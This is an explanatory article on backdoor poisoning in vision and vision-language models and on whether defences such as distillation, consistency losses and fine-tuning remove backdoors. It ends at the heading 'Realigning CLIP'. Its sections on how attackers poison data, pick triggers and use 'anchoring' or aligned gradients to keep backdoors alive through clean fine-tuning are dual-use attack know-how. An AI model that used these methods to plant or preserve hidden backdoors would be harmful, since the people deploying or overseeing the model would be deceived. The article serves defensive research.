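# Defences against backdoor poisoning in vision models and whether they hold on out-of-distribution inputs

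## Backdoors in vision models and three kinds of distribution shift

A backdoor is a rule, learned in training, that makes a machine-learning model give an output chosen by an attacker whenever the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. On every other input the model works as its owner expects. Attackers usually install backdoors by data poisoning, which means altering a small share of the training examples. Vision models are exposed to this because few of their users control all of the training. Companies rent training from cloud services, download trained networks from public repositories and gather images from the open web. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gave the standard example, a street-sign detector that mistook a stop sign for a speed-limit sign when the stop sign had a yellow Post-it note on it.

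*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) analysed 183 papers that proposed backdoor defences between 2018 and 2025. Researchers usually test a defence by putting the original trigger on images much like those the model was trained on. This doesn't show whether the defence also works on out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the training data. The answer depends on which data differ and what they differ from.

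### How poisoned training installs a backdoor

Take a classifier that sorts small photographs into ten classes and learns from 50,000 labelled images. An attacker picks 500 images, none of them showing an aeroplane, pastes a white square of 3×3 pixels into the lower right corner of each, and changes their labels to "aeroplane". The poisoning rate, the share of training examples that the attacker has altered, is 500 in 50,000, or 1%. Abad and colleagues found 1% and 5% to be the commonest rates in the literature. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, write the pasting step as

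T(x) = x ⊙ (1 − m) + p ⊙ m

where x is the image, p the pattern, m a mask that equals 1 where the square goes and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplication pixel by pixel.

The victim then trains in the ordinary way, adjusting the network's weights to lower its total error:

error on clean pairs (x, y) + error on poisoned pairs (T(x), t)

Here y is the true label and t is the attacker's target, "aeroplane". The clean pairs teach normal recognition. The poisoned images show frogs, ships and trucks, but they all contain the white square, so the easiest way to predict their assigned label is to respond to the square. A large network can learn to do this while losing almost no accuracy on the other 49,500 images. Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters devoted to the trigger in a classifier of handwritten digits. In the street-sign detector, they found groups of neurons near the output that fired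 only when the trigger was present.

This is why ordinary quality control fails. A buyer tests the network on clean held-out images, and none of them triggers the second rule.

The example is a dirty-label attack because it changes the labels. In a clean-label attack, the altered images keep their correct labels, which makes them harder for a human inspector to spot. Some attackers can only add examples to a dataset, while others control the whole training process and can add any loss term they choose.

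### Attack success rate and clean utility

Two numbers describe a poisoned classifier f. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, define them as probabilities over a set of test images:

Clean accuracy = Pr[ f(x) = y ]

Attack success rate (ASR) = Pr[ f(T(x)) = t ]

*Lilith* (Feng, Su and colleagues, 2026) computes ASR only on images whose true class is not the target. Without this restriction, a perfect classifier that ignored the white square would still score an ASR of 10% on ten equally common classes, because it would correctly label the aeroplanes as the target class. Even with the restriction, a clean model's ASR is a little above zero, because some of its mistakes land on the target class. An ASR of 3% after a defence may therefore mean a weak surviving backdoor or no backdoor at all, and distinguishing the two requires the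 same measurement on a model that nobody poisoned.

Defence papers need to report both attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy. If the attacker's target label is "aeroplane", a network that gives that answer for every image has an ASR of 100%, but nobody would deploy it. A network that always answers "frog" has an ASR of zero, so a defence that produced it would look flawless if only ASR were reported. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result, in which ordinary fine-tuning on clean data cut ASR to 0.20% but also cut the model's score on clean questions from 83.56 to 8.66. Many defence papers still omit at least one of the two measures. Abad and colleagues found ASR in about 65% of those at AI conferences and 80% of those at security conferences, but clean accuracy in only 48% and 39%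 respectively.

Accuracy has no obvious meaning for models that write captions, so researchers use the CIDEr score, which measures how closely a caption matches reference captions written by people. CIDEr is not a percentage, and good models can score above 100. "Clean utility" covers both accuracy and CIDEr. For captions, ASR is the share of triggered images whose captions contain the attacker's phrase. *Backdooring Vision-Language Models with Out-Of-Distribution Data* (Lyu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack, VLOOD, that inserts a fixed phrase into an otherwise accurate caption, so a model can have a high caption score on triggered images and still be backdoored.

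### Four common triggers

The white square is a patch trigger, and researchers call the attack BadNets after the paper that introduced it.

*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Blended attack, which mixes a second picture k, such as a cartoon, into the whole image x: T(x) = αk + (1 − α)x. When α is small, the cartoon is only faintly visible.

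*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) bends the image slightly along a fixed, smooth displacement field instead of adding new content. People rarely notice the warp, but networks detect it easily. The attack also trains on images with other, random warps under their true labels, so that the network responds to the chosen warp and not to warping in general.

ISSBA uses sample-specific triggers, which differ from image to image. In *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, Li, Li and colleagues (2020) train an encoder network to hide a short text string in a picture as faint noise. The string stays the same but the noise depends on the picture, so a defender who searches for one pattern common to all the poisoned images will not find one.

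### Classifiers, CLIP-style models and caption writers

An image classifier turns a picture into one score per class and picks the highest. Most work on backdoors concerns models of this kind.

The second kind compares images with text. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced the main example, CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, and each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that works as a position in space. Training pulls the embeddings of matching pairs together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart, which is called contrastive learning. To classify a photograph, the user embeds a phrase for each class and picks the one whose embedding is nearest to the image's.

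Multimodal contrastive models train on image-text pairs rather than class labels, so an attacker pairs triggered images with texts about the target. Training then moves every triggered image towards those texts in the embedding space. The review *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026) describes the backdoor as a change in the geometry of the representation as well as in the final decision, and reports that poisoning less than 0.1% of the data can suffice. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) stresses that the attack is practical because contrastive models learn from uncurated web data.

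Captioning models connect an image encoder to a large language model through an adapter, a smaller component that converts image features into a form the language model can read. With encoder E, adapter P, language model M and a text prompt q, the output is M(P(E(x)), q). The adapter is a small trainable module called the Q-Former in BLIP-2, a single linear layer in MiniGPT-4 and a two-layer network in LLaVA-1.5. Developers who tailor such a system to a new task often train only the adapter. Yang and colleagues assume that the attacker also alters only the adapter, because the encoder and language model are public and anyone can compare the delivered weights with the released ones. Both these systems and CLIP-style models are called vision-language models.

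### When a defender can act, and with what

Before training, a defender can search the dataset for poisoned examples and remove them. During training, the defender can change the procedure to keep the model from learning the backdoor. Once the model is trained, the defender can inspect it for a backdoor or change its weights until the backdoor no longer works, which is called purification. At test time, the defender can screen or alter each incoming image, but this leaves the backdoor in the weights. Nearly 60% of the defences that Abad and colleagues surveyed act after training, and about 33% act during it.

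What defenders can access varies more than the timing does. A company that trains its own model has all the data and weights but doesn't know which examples are poisoned. Someone who downloads a model has the weights and perhaps some images. Yu and colleagues assume a defender with no images, whose only evidence is the weights of the last layer. A customer of a hosted model has the least access, since they can send it queries but can't see inside it.

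Two assets matter most for the losses that later sections examine: a set of clean images and a clean pretrained model. Defence papers often assume that the defender has some of the original training data, which Abad and colleagues consider unrealistic for models that spread through public repositories. They suggest that images with the same statistical properties are a fairer assumption. A clean pretrained model shows how a model without a backdoor behaves, and one often exists for captioning models. In Yang and colleagues' work, the defender has the public adapter weights from before the suspect fine-tuning, the suspect weights, and a small clean set (64 images in the main experiments). The buyer of a classifier that someone else trained from scratch has no such earlier version.

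### Content shift, trigger shift and defence-data shift

The attack success rate (ASR) after a defence depends on the images that carry the trigger, the trigger itself, and the data the defender used. In the standard test, all three match the original training. "Out-of-distribution" can refer to a mismatch in any of them, and its meaning varies between papers.

*Content shift* means that the triggered test images come from a different domain than the poisoned training images, while the trigger stays the same. In *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models from Domain Shift*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2024) created this shift by using an image generator to redraw training pictures in an Expressionist style. They poisoned some of the redrawn pictures, then tested the trigger on ordinary photographs from COCO, a standard collection of captioned everyday scenes. An attacker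 without access to data like the user's cannot avoid this shift.

*Trigger shift* means that the trigger at test time differs from the one in the poisoned data. In a mild form used by Chen and colleagues in 2017, the poisoned training faces had a pair of glasses blended in at 20% strength, too faint to notice easily, and the attacker then wore fully visible glasses at test time. Feng and colleagues define a stricter form, in which every poisoned image carries the same trigger and the test triggers come from a family that excludes it. How well a backdoor responds to different triggers depends partly on what the attacker wanted. Chen and colleagues counted it as a fault if the wrong pair of glasses activated the backdoor, and WaNet uses random warps in training to make the network selective.

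In *defence-data shift*, the defender's clean data come from a different distribution than the model's training data. In *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data*, Pang, Sun and colleagues (2022) took networks trained on CIFAR-10 (small images in ten object classes) or GTSRB (traffic signs) and tried to cleanse them of backdoors using images from Tiny-ImageNet. Tiny-ImageNet is a general collection whose images need not belong to any of the classes the networks were trained on.

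Success under one shift is no evidence about the other two, because each test varies one ingredient and holds the rest fixed. Suppose a defender purifies a traffic-sign classifier with holiday photographs, and the white square used as the trigger stops working. The defence has succeeded under defence-data shift, but the defender has only tested it on traffic signs with a white square, not on triggered paintings or with a grey triangle. If the defender instead reconstructs the square and retrains the network to ignore it, the square might fail on images of every kind while another shape that activates the same internal features still works.

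Content shift can also make an attack fail without any defence. In Liang and colleagues' Expressionist experiment, the patch trigger succeeded on only 7.68% of COCO images against an undefended model, whereas the blended trigger succeeded on 99.20%. A defence tested there only against the patch trigger would appear to work even if it did nothing. Measuring a defence's effect therefore requires running the undefended model through the same shifted test.

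### Knowledge distillation and KL divergence

Many of these defences use knowledge distillation, which trains one model (the student) to imitate another (the teacher, or reference model). *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton et al., 2015) presents the technique as a way to transfer what a large model has learned to a smaller one.

The student learns from the teacher's full set of probabilities and not just from its top answer. A label says "cat". A teacher that gives 70% to cat, 20% to dog and 10% to fox also conveys that this cat looks somewhat like a dog, and *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) explains the method's value by this extra information. Trained networks tend to be overconfident, however, and put nearly everything on one class. Distillation therefore usually divides the network's raw scores z by a number τ, the temperature, before turning them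 into probabilities:

p(class i) = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

Raw scores of 4, 2 and 0 become about 87%, 12% and 2% at τ = 1, and about 51%, 31% and 19% at τ = 4. The order does not change, but at τ = 4 the smaller values are large enough for the student to learn from them.

Training also needs a measure of how badly the student's probabilities q miss the teacher's probabilities p. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

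KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ more. For the teacher above, a student that assigns 50%, 30% and 20% has a divergence of about 0.09 (with natural logarithms), while one that assigns 98% to dog and 1% to each of the others has a divergence of about 2.9. The penalty is largest when the teacher gives a class a high probability and the student gives it one near zero. Swapping p and q generally gives a different number, so the order of the models matters. For a captioning model, the same comparison applies to the probabilities over the next word.

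The divergence is an average over the images the trainer feeds to both models, so it does not directly constrain the student's behaviour on other images. The choice of images can therefore matter as much as the choice of teacher. Pang and colleagues use the suspect network itself as the teacher, reasoning that clean images never activate its backdoor and so never pass it on. *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (Ma, 2025) shows that a student can also acquire a backdoor from a clean teacher. The attacker adds triggered images to the distillation data, manipulated so that the clean teacher already assigns them to the target class. The student learns from these outputs to associate the trigger with that class.

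## How preservation and consistency losses act on a backdoor

A clean-knowledge preservation loss compares two models on the same clean image, while a consistency loss compares one model's outputs on two versions of an image. Neither formula contains the trigger, which the defender usually doesn't know, so any effect on the backdoor must come through the training images or through weights the backdoor shares with normal recognition.

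### The two formulas

With a reference model R and a model M in training, the usual preservation loss is

preservation loss = average over clean x of KL( R(x) ‖ M(x) )

*Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) gives this form for ordinary distillation. Some versions compare raw scores or internal features instead of probabilities. *How to Inject Backdoors with Better Consistency* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) proves that, for a model that stays close to its reference, the KL divergence is at most about half the summed squared difference between the two models' raw scores. Penalising that difference therefore also limits the divergence.

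The consistency loss needs no reference model:

consistency loss = average over x of d( M(x), M(A(x)) )

Here A alters the image, for instance by cropping it, changing its colours or adding noise, and d is a distance between outputs or features. Many defences choose the alteration at random, but some search for the one that makes d largest. For example, the defence of Hong and colleagues searches for the small change δ that maximises KL( M(x) ‖ M(x + δ) ), then trains the model to reduce that divergence.

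Like any distillation loss, a preservation loss constrains the model only on the images used, so a model can match its reference on every clean photograph and still respond to a trigger such as a white square in the corner. A consistency loss requires two outputs to agree but does not specify the correct output. A network that gives every image the same label satisfies it perfectly, so defenders combine it with an ordinary training loss. The consistency loss also does not constrain how the model responds to changes that A never produces.

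*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) makes the first gap precise for linear classifiers, which multiply each input number by a weight and add up the results. Suppose each image is a list of d numbers, and the clean images all lie in a subspace with fewer than d dimensions. The attacker adds a fixed pattern perpendicular to that subspace. The classifier's weight in that direction has no effect on clean images, so poisoned examples can set it freely. Given enough of them, a learner that fits its training set perfectly will, with high probability, assign the attacker's label to nearly all triggered images and still make few mistakes on clean ones. The number of poisoned examples required doesn't grow with the clean set, so the poisoning rate can shrink towards zero as the clean set grows. If d is large enough, even a random pattern is nearly perpendicular to the clean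 images, so the attacker doesn't need to know what those images look like.

### A two-class example

The numbers in this example are an illustration and not measurements. A classifier has to choose between "frog", the true class, and "aeroplane", the attacker's target. Its margin is the raw score for frog minus the raw score for aeroplane:

margin = a − v·t

The evidence for "frog" from the image's content is a, and the trigger weight v is how strongly the learned backdoor shifts the prediction towards "aeroplane". From here on, t is the strength with which the network detects the trigger, from 0 (no trigger) to 1 (full strength), and no longer the target label. The classifier predicts "frog" when the margin is positive, and its probability for "frog" is 1 / (1 + exp(−margin)).

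With a = 4 and no trigger, the margin is 4 and the probability of "frog" is 98%. With v = 6 and a full-strength trigger, the margin is 4 − 6 = −2, the probability falls to 12%, and the classifier predicts "aeroplane". In *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense*, Yang, Xu and colleagues describe how the trigger in a real backdoor likewise raises the target class's raw score abnormally, and the prediction flips once that score is the highest.

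Now add a preservation loss. Let r be the reference model's probability for "frog" and s the probability from the model in training. The slope of the loss with respect to the trigger weight is

slope in v = t·(r − s)

Training lowers v when the slope is positive and raises it when the slope is negative. On a clean image t = 0, so the slope is zero whatever r and s are. Using more clean images, a better reference model or a heavier penalty keeps the slope at zero, because each of these only multiplies or averages zeros.

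### How far the zero-gradient argument holds in real networks

*Fine-Pruning* (2018) argued early on that fine-tuning on clean data may not remove a backdoor. In poisoned face and speech recognition networks, it found neurons that were dormant on clean inputs and active on triggered ones. Gradient descent changes a neuron's weights only if some training input activates it, so clean fine-tuning should leave these neurons unchanged.

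The measurements only partly fit the argument. Fine-tuning a traffic-sign detector on clean images lowered the attack's success only from 99.1% to 92.1%. (This attack had no target class, so any wrong sign counted as a success.) In the speech network, success fell from 77% to 43.5%, and in the face network from 100% to 0%. The face result could not occur in the two-class example. Either clean faces partly activated the backdoor neurons, or the backdoor relied on weights that also process clean faces.

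Later work mostly found clean fine-tuning too weak to remove backdoors. *BAN* (2024) repeats the explanation that clean data don't activate the backdoor, and so adds worst-case noise to the network's neurons during fine-tuning. *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023) instead argues that the weights barely move because a poisoned network already fits clean images well, leaving little error to correct. A shortage of clean images doesn't fully explain the weakness, because *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) found that the backdoor survived even when all the available clean samples were used. Between the poisoned weights and the fine-tuned ones, the loss on clean images fell steadily, but the loss on the backdoor task stayed low, which means the backdoor still worked.

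### What can still shrink the trigger weight

**Weight decay** is a routine part of training that shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. The ordinary loss pushes back up the weights that clean images depend on, but not v, so in principle v decays to zero. This fits *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022), which proves that enough clean fine-tuning removes a backdoor if the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction by at least some fixed amount. The clean loss in the two-class example is flat in v, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Weight decay adds the missing curvature and puts the lowest point at v = 0.

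Weight decay shrinks v slowly. Under plain gradient descent, each step multiplies v by 1 minus the product of the learning rate and the decay rate. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a decay rate of 0.0005, a clean-up of 2,000 steps reduces v from 6 to 5.94, and halving it would take about 139,000 steps. A penalty on unusually large weights could also miss the backdoor. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2020) suggests that backdoors can work through many redundant neurons, none of which needs an extreme weight.

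**Shared parameters** are probably the more important route. In a real network, the filters that detect a trigger may also help to recognise frogs. Clean training changes those filters whenever the model's outputs on clean inputs differ from their targets, and v changes with them. *Fine-Pruning* tests this with an attack that forces the backdoor into neurons that clean inputs use. Fine-tuning then lowered the attack's success rate on traffic signs from 89.9% to 41.9%, a far larger drop than for the ordinary backdoor. In the speech network, though, success fell only from 78% to 52%, a slightly smaller drop than without the forced sharing.

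Sharing exposes a backdoor to change but doesn't fix the direction of the change. After one small training step on clean data, the loss on the backdoor task changes by roughly

−(learning rate) × (clean gradient · backdoor gradient)

A training step weakens the backdoor if the gradients for the clean and backdoor tasks point in opposing directions, but helps both tasks if they point in similar directions. *BadCLIP++* (2026), an attack on CLIP-style models, derives a related bound and concludes that clean fine-tuning does not reduce the attack success rate (ASR) when the gradients are aligned and the learning rate is small. An attacker who can arrange that alignment can therefore use the shared parameters to help the backdoor survive clean fine-tuning.

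**A consistency loss** can act on v directly, provided its alterations activate the trigger detector. Suppose the detection strength is τ for the altered image A(x) and zero for the original. The two margins then differ by v·τ, so a squared-difference penalty has a slope of 2vτ² in v. At v = 6, the slope is 12 for an alteration that fully reproduces the trigger (τ = 1), 0.12 for one that slightly resembles it (τ = 0.1), and zero for one that doesn't resemble it.

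Singh, Croce and Hein (2024), in *Perturb and Recover*, ran an experiment close to this calculation. They poisoned a CLIP model using faint coloured stripes over the whole image as the trigger, and the ASR was 95.6%. CleanCLIP, a defence whose loss includes a consistency term over strongly altered images, reduced it to 61.8%. When they added stripes to CleanCLIP's alterations, the ASR fell to 0.1%. Adding stripes did little against a different trigger, the word "Watermarked" in red letters, where the ASR fell from 42.4% to 34.6%. They also gave the consistency term more weight against a striped patch. Even 1,000 times the normal weight hardly changed the ASR, although it reduced clean accuracy. This result matches the example's prediction when τ is near zero.

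A search for the worst alteration spares the defender from guessing the trigger, but the defender must still decide where to search. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, studied a close relative of the consistency loss. Adversarial training looks for the altered image on which the network makes the largest error, within an allowed set of alterations, and trains the network to give that image its original label. On CIFAR-10, two allowed sets had nearly opposite effects:

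- When the search could shift pixels slightly out of position, the ASR of a patch trigger fell from 100% to 3.03%. A blended cartoon trigger largely survived.
- When the search could change each pixel's value by up to 4 steps out of 255, the blended trigger's ASR fell from 98.47% to 4.56%. The patch still worked every time at 12 steps. It failed at 16, by which point clean accuracy was down to about 70%.

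A patch changes a few pixels greatly, so it lies far outside a set that allows only small changes to each pixel. But a slight displacement easily distorts a 3×3 checkerboard, which Gao and colleagues suspect is why it works. Random alterations of the same two kinds did much worse at similar clean accuracy, with ASRs of 45% and 57%. Combining both searches reduced the average ASR over seven attacks to 2.44%, but average clean accuracy also fell from 94.41% to 81.60%, which is a large loss on an easy dataset.

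### A smaller trigger weight may protect only familiar images

Suppose one of these routes has halved the trigger weight, from 6 to 3. On the familiar frog, the margin under a full trigger is now 4 − 3 = 1, so the classifier labels the image correctly. A defender who tests only such images will measure an ASR of zero. An unfamiliar image, such as a painting of a frog, may contain less evidence for its true class. If a = 2, the margin is 2 − 3 = −1 and the attack succeeds.

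| Image | a | v | t | Margin | Probability of "frog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, no trigger | 4 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 98% |
| Familiar, trigger, no defence | 4 | 6 | 1 | −2 | 12% |
| Familiar, trigger, after defence | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 73% |
| Unfamiliar, trigger, after defence | 2 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 27% |
| Unfamiliar, weakly detected trigger, no defence | 2 | 6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 55% |

The attack succeeds whenever t is larger than a/v. This threshold is 4/6 for the familiar image before the defence and 2/3, the same value, for the unfamiliar image after it. The defence halves the trigger weight, but the unfamiliar image also has half the content evidence, so the two changes cancel.

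The last row of the table shows the opposite case. The network may detect the trigger less well on images unlike its training data. If t drops to 0.3, the undefended backdoor contributes 6 × 0.3 = 1.8, so the margin stays positive for a = 4 and, barely, for a = 2. The ASR is therefore zero, even though the backdoor is as strong as before. Content shift can make a defence look better or worse than in the standard test, depending on whether a or t falls faster. The formula doesn't determine which falls faster, so this has to be measured.

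A defender can also lower ASR by raising a while leaving v unchanged. *Logit-Margin Repulsion* does this in its first stage. It estimates the attacker's target class, then trains on clean images of other classes until some other class's raw score is at least 3 points above the suspected class's. In the two-class example, raising a from 4 to 7 gives a triggered margin of 7 − 6 = 1 with the backdoor intact. If a is only half as large on an unfamiliar image, the margin there is 3.5 − 6 = −2.5. *Logit-Margin Repulsion* then prunes the last-layer channels whose weights for the suspected class changed most, to keep the backdoor from returning in later fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10 the complete method reduced the ASR of a patch trigger from 96% to 0.44%, but this result doesn't separate the effect of the margin from that of the pruning.

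### Clean and poisoned reference models

The choice of reference model does not affect the slope in v on strictly clean images. It matters a great deal when t is above zero, either because triggered images have slipped into the defender's data or because some ordinary images partly activate the trigger detector. The following example uses a full trigger and a = 4 in both models.

If the reference is clean and the model is poisoned, then r = 0.98 and s = 0.12. The slope is +0.86, and training lowers v. If the reference is poisoned and the model starts out clean, then r = 0.12 and s = 0.98. The slope is −0.86, and training adds the backdoor to the model. If both have the same backdoor, they agree, so the slope is zero and training leaves the backdoor in place.

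Training the student to match a clean reference on clean images can also weaken the backdoor. Clean and triggered images pass through the same parameters, and the reference pulls these towards features that formed without a trigger. Lyu and colleagues found that the preservation loss in their own attack, VLOOD, erased the backdoor they were trying to install.

Hong and colleagues tested whether a poisoned reference, in this case a teacher model, passes its backdoor to a student. They trained ten teachers on CIFAR-10, each with a different backdoor, and distilled each into a fresh student. With 10,000 clean images from the teachers' training distribution, the backdoors did not transfer, as expected from the zero slope. They then tried three methods that do not need the original data. Two generate synthetic images, and the third cuts patches from a single unrelated picture. Depending on the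 method, three to eight of the ten backdoors transferred to the student with an ASR above 90%.

The synthetic images are fairly easy to explain. This kind of generator searches for images on which the teacher's and student's outputs differ most. The outputs of a poisoned teacher and a clean student differ strongly on triggered images, so the search can recreate something like the trigger. The patches are harder to explain, since they contained no trigger and the teacher had no part in making them. Hong and colleagues conclude that the teacher's probabilities alone can carry the backdoor, and the two-class example suggests one way this could happen. If an odd patch activates the trigger detector at t = 0.3, the slope is about −0.025, some 35 times weaker than for a full trigger. But the slope has the same sign on every such patch, and training goes through the patches many times, so the small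 effects could add up.

An attacker can also choose a trigger that already occurs in clean data. *INK* (2023) uses a natural image feature as its trigger, and its students' ASR was similar to or higher than their teachers', in some cases after distillation on a different dataset. Results from language models are consistent with this. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) found that existing backdoors did not reliably survive distillation, but that an attacker could build a trigger that did. When *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (2026) removed the differences between the teacher's probabilities on triggered and clean inputs, the student's difference fell almost to zero. In the formula, removing the teacher's differences amounts to making r the same with and without the trigger.

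A clean reference can also fail. In Ma's attack, the clean teacher already assigns the triggered images to the target class, so r is low and v rises, as with a poisoned teacher.

Defenders who have no clean model must make do with the poisoned one, and they have found three ways to use it:

- They can fine-tune a copy on clean images and take the copy as the teacher. *Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?* (2024) compared several teachers for image encoders and found this one the most effective. By the zero-gradient argument, such a copy may keep part of the backdoor.
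- They can discard the part of its output that the attacker controls. Huo and Wolter (2025), in *NT-ML*, noticed that a network with a patch backdoor usually ranks the true class second on triggered images, so that its top two guesses include the true class more than 80% of the time. In terms of the example, a survives underneath v·t. They drop each image's labelled class from the network's output and train a second network on the remaining probabilities.
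- They can reverse the sign of the loss. Singh and colleagues push the model's features on clean images away from those of the poisoned model until the average squared distance passes 2.15, out of a possible 4, while the ordinary CLIP loss restores accuracy.

The reversed loss also uses only clean images, so it presumably works by moving shared parameters a long way rather than by acting on the trigger weight directly. Its results are accordingly uneven. It lowered the ASR of the faint stripes from 95.6% to 0.1%, but lowered that of a striped patch only from 99.8% to 42.4%.

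### The same loss in an attacker's hands

An attacker who starts from a clean model wants to raise v without changing anything else. Poisoned examples raise v, but with little data they also change the model's behaviour on clean images, and a careful buyer might notice. A preservation loss prevents this by holding a at its original value of 4 on clean images. Because the loss has zero slope in v, it does not stop v from rising from 0 to 6, which limits its use as a defence and makes it useful to an attacker.

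Zhang and colleagues built such an attack and call the loss "anchoring". Its training objective is

[ error on clean and poisoned examples + λ × anchoring loss on clean examples ] / (1 + λ)

where the anchoring loss is the summed squared difference between the new raw scores and those of the original clean model, and λ sets its weight. They inserted a patch backdoor into a CIFAR-10 classifier with only 640 images. Without anchoring, the ASR was 97.63% and clean accuracy fell from 94.72% to 93.58%. With anchoring, the ASR was almost the same, at 97.28%, and clean accuracy was 94.41%. The KL divergence from the original model on clean images fell from 0.071 to 0.014, so the poisoned model resembled the clean one image by image as well as in overall accuracy.

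They also explain why such a small change is enough. When a trigger sits where clean images hardly vary, such as a blank corner, a slight change to the network's weights can install the backdoor. This is close to the perpendicular pattern of Manoj and Blum. But the backdoor and normal recognition are not completely separate in real networks. When Zhang and colleagues made λ too large, the ASR dropped, which suggests that the two still shared some parameters. Whether a preservation loss hides a backdoor or erases it can therefore depend on how heavily the loss is weighted relative to the poisoned examples.

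Anchoring also makes the backdoor harder to remove. Zhang and colleagues tested ordinary fine-tuning on three poisoned networks, giving the defender 2,000 images. Fine-tuning completely removed the backdoor from a network that had learned it from scratch, partly removed one inserted into a clean network without anchoring, and failed to remove the anchored one. The anchored network already behaved almost exactly like its clean original on clean images, so fine-tuning had very little error to correct. Neural attention distillation, which makes a student's internal attention maps match a teacher's, removed the anchored backdoor almost completely, but the defender in that test had a separate clean network to use as the teacher.

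## The case that matching clean behaviour removes a backdoor

The anchored backdoor survived fine-tuning but not distillation from a separate clean network. Results like this support the optimistic view that a defender can remove a backdoor without finding the trigger, by training the model to behave as a clean one would.

The argument is that a preservation loss on strictly clean images, though it does not directly affect the trigger weight, can remove a backdoor by constraining the filters that the backdoor shares with normal recognition. Matching a reference on every class probability or internal feature constrains those filters much more tightly than a single label does. A backdoor also requires the network to represent an image of a frog with the trigger very differently from the same image without it. If training arranges images by their content, the two representations should end up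 close together, and the trigger should lose its effect. Experiments on classifiers, CLIP-style models and captioning models all include cases where this kind of training cut the attack success rate (ASR) from nearly 100% to a few per cent or zero.

### Distilling classifiers on clean images

Huo and Wolter credit *Neural Attention Distillation* (2021), or NAD, with being the first defence to use distillation against backdoors. The defender fine-tunes a copy of the poisoned network on a small clean set and uses this copy as the teacher. The poisoned network itself is the student. It trains on clean images with a penalty for differences between its attention maps and the teacher's. An attention map shows where in the image a layer responds strongly. A common version adds up the squared activations of the layer's C feature maps at each position:

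attention map = F₁² + F₂² + … + F_C²

A white square in the corner of a frog photo may draw a poisoned network's attention away from the frog. Training the network to match the teacher's attention maps is intended to move its attention back.

Huo and Wolter later ran NAD against six attacks on CIFAR-10, with a clean set equal to 5% of the training data. NAD cut the ASR from 97.89% to 3.74% for a patch trigger and from 92.34% to 0.94% for WaNet. It did worst against Label-Consistent, where the ASR fell only from 99.97% to 44.86%. Label-Consistent is a clean-label attack that makes images of the target class harder to recognise so that the network has to rely on the trigger. The average ASR over all six attacks fell from 94.43% to 11.97%, and clean accuracy fell from 91.12% to 86.90%.

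Plain fine-tuning, which uses no teacher, reduced the average ASR almost as much in the same comparison, to 13.19%, but accuracy fell further, to 84.39%. The attention maps therefore reduced ASR by about one more percentage point on CIFAR-10 and mainly helped preserve accuracy. They helped more on traffic signs, where the average ASR was 25.06% with NAD and 35.05% with fine-tuning, although neither figure is low.

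These fine-tuning results look much better than most of those in the previous section, probably because this fine-tuning was aggressive. A network that loses almost seven points of accuracy has probably changed a lot from its poisoned state, and that change can damage a backdoor whatever clean behaviour the training loss rewards. With CLIP, too, it is unclear whether matching clean behaviour removes the backdoor or whether the large change to the network does.

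Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022) also criticised NAD for leaving too high an ASR and lowering accuracy. Their version, described in *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation*, trains the student to match the relations among the teacher's attention maps. It achieved an ASR up to 94.85% lower than NAD's and accuracy up to 3.23% higher.

Huo and Wolter's own defence, NT-ML, needs no trusted teacher. It assumes that the defender has the poisoned training set and a small clean set, and controls the training. The defender trains one network normally, then trains a second on the first one's probabilities for every class except the labelled one. This step alone did little on CIFAR-10, where the second network's average ASR was still 78.31%, and 91.17% for the patch trigger.

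The two networks then train together on the clean images, which Huo and Wolter call mutual learning. The second network minimises

0.6 × KL divergence from the first network's probabilities + 0.4 × classification error

while the first network minimises

squared difference from the second network's feature maps + 2 × classification error

The second network thus learns accuracy from the first, while the first takes on features in which the backdoor is weaker, making it a safer teacher. After this stage, the second network's average ASR was 3.30% and its clean accuracy was 88.02%. The Label-Consistent attack, which had largely survived NAD, had an ASR of 1.92%.

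Huo and Wolter also counted how often triggered images received their true label, which few defence papers report. The share rose from 14.40% to 74.34% on average. For Refool, an attack that uses a reflection as its trigger, the ASR was 3.62%, but only 43.67% of triggered images received their true label. Huo and Wolter suspect that the reflections themselves make the images hard to recognise.

NT-ML is better evidence for matching than NAD, because it clearly beat fine-tuning on the same amount of clean data. When only one network learned from the other, the result was either high accuracy with a high ASR or a low ASR with low accuracy. But the method also retrains on the poisoned data, so its results can't be attributed to the clean images alone. Someone who has only the finished model could not use the method.

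### Realigning CLIP

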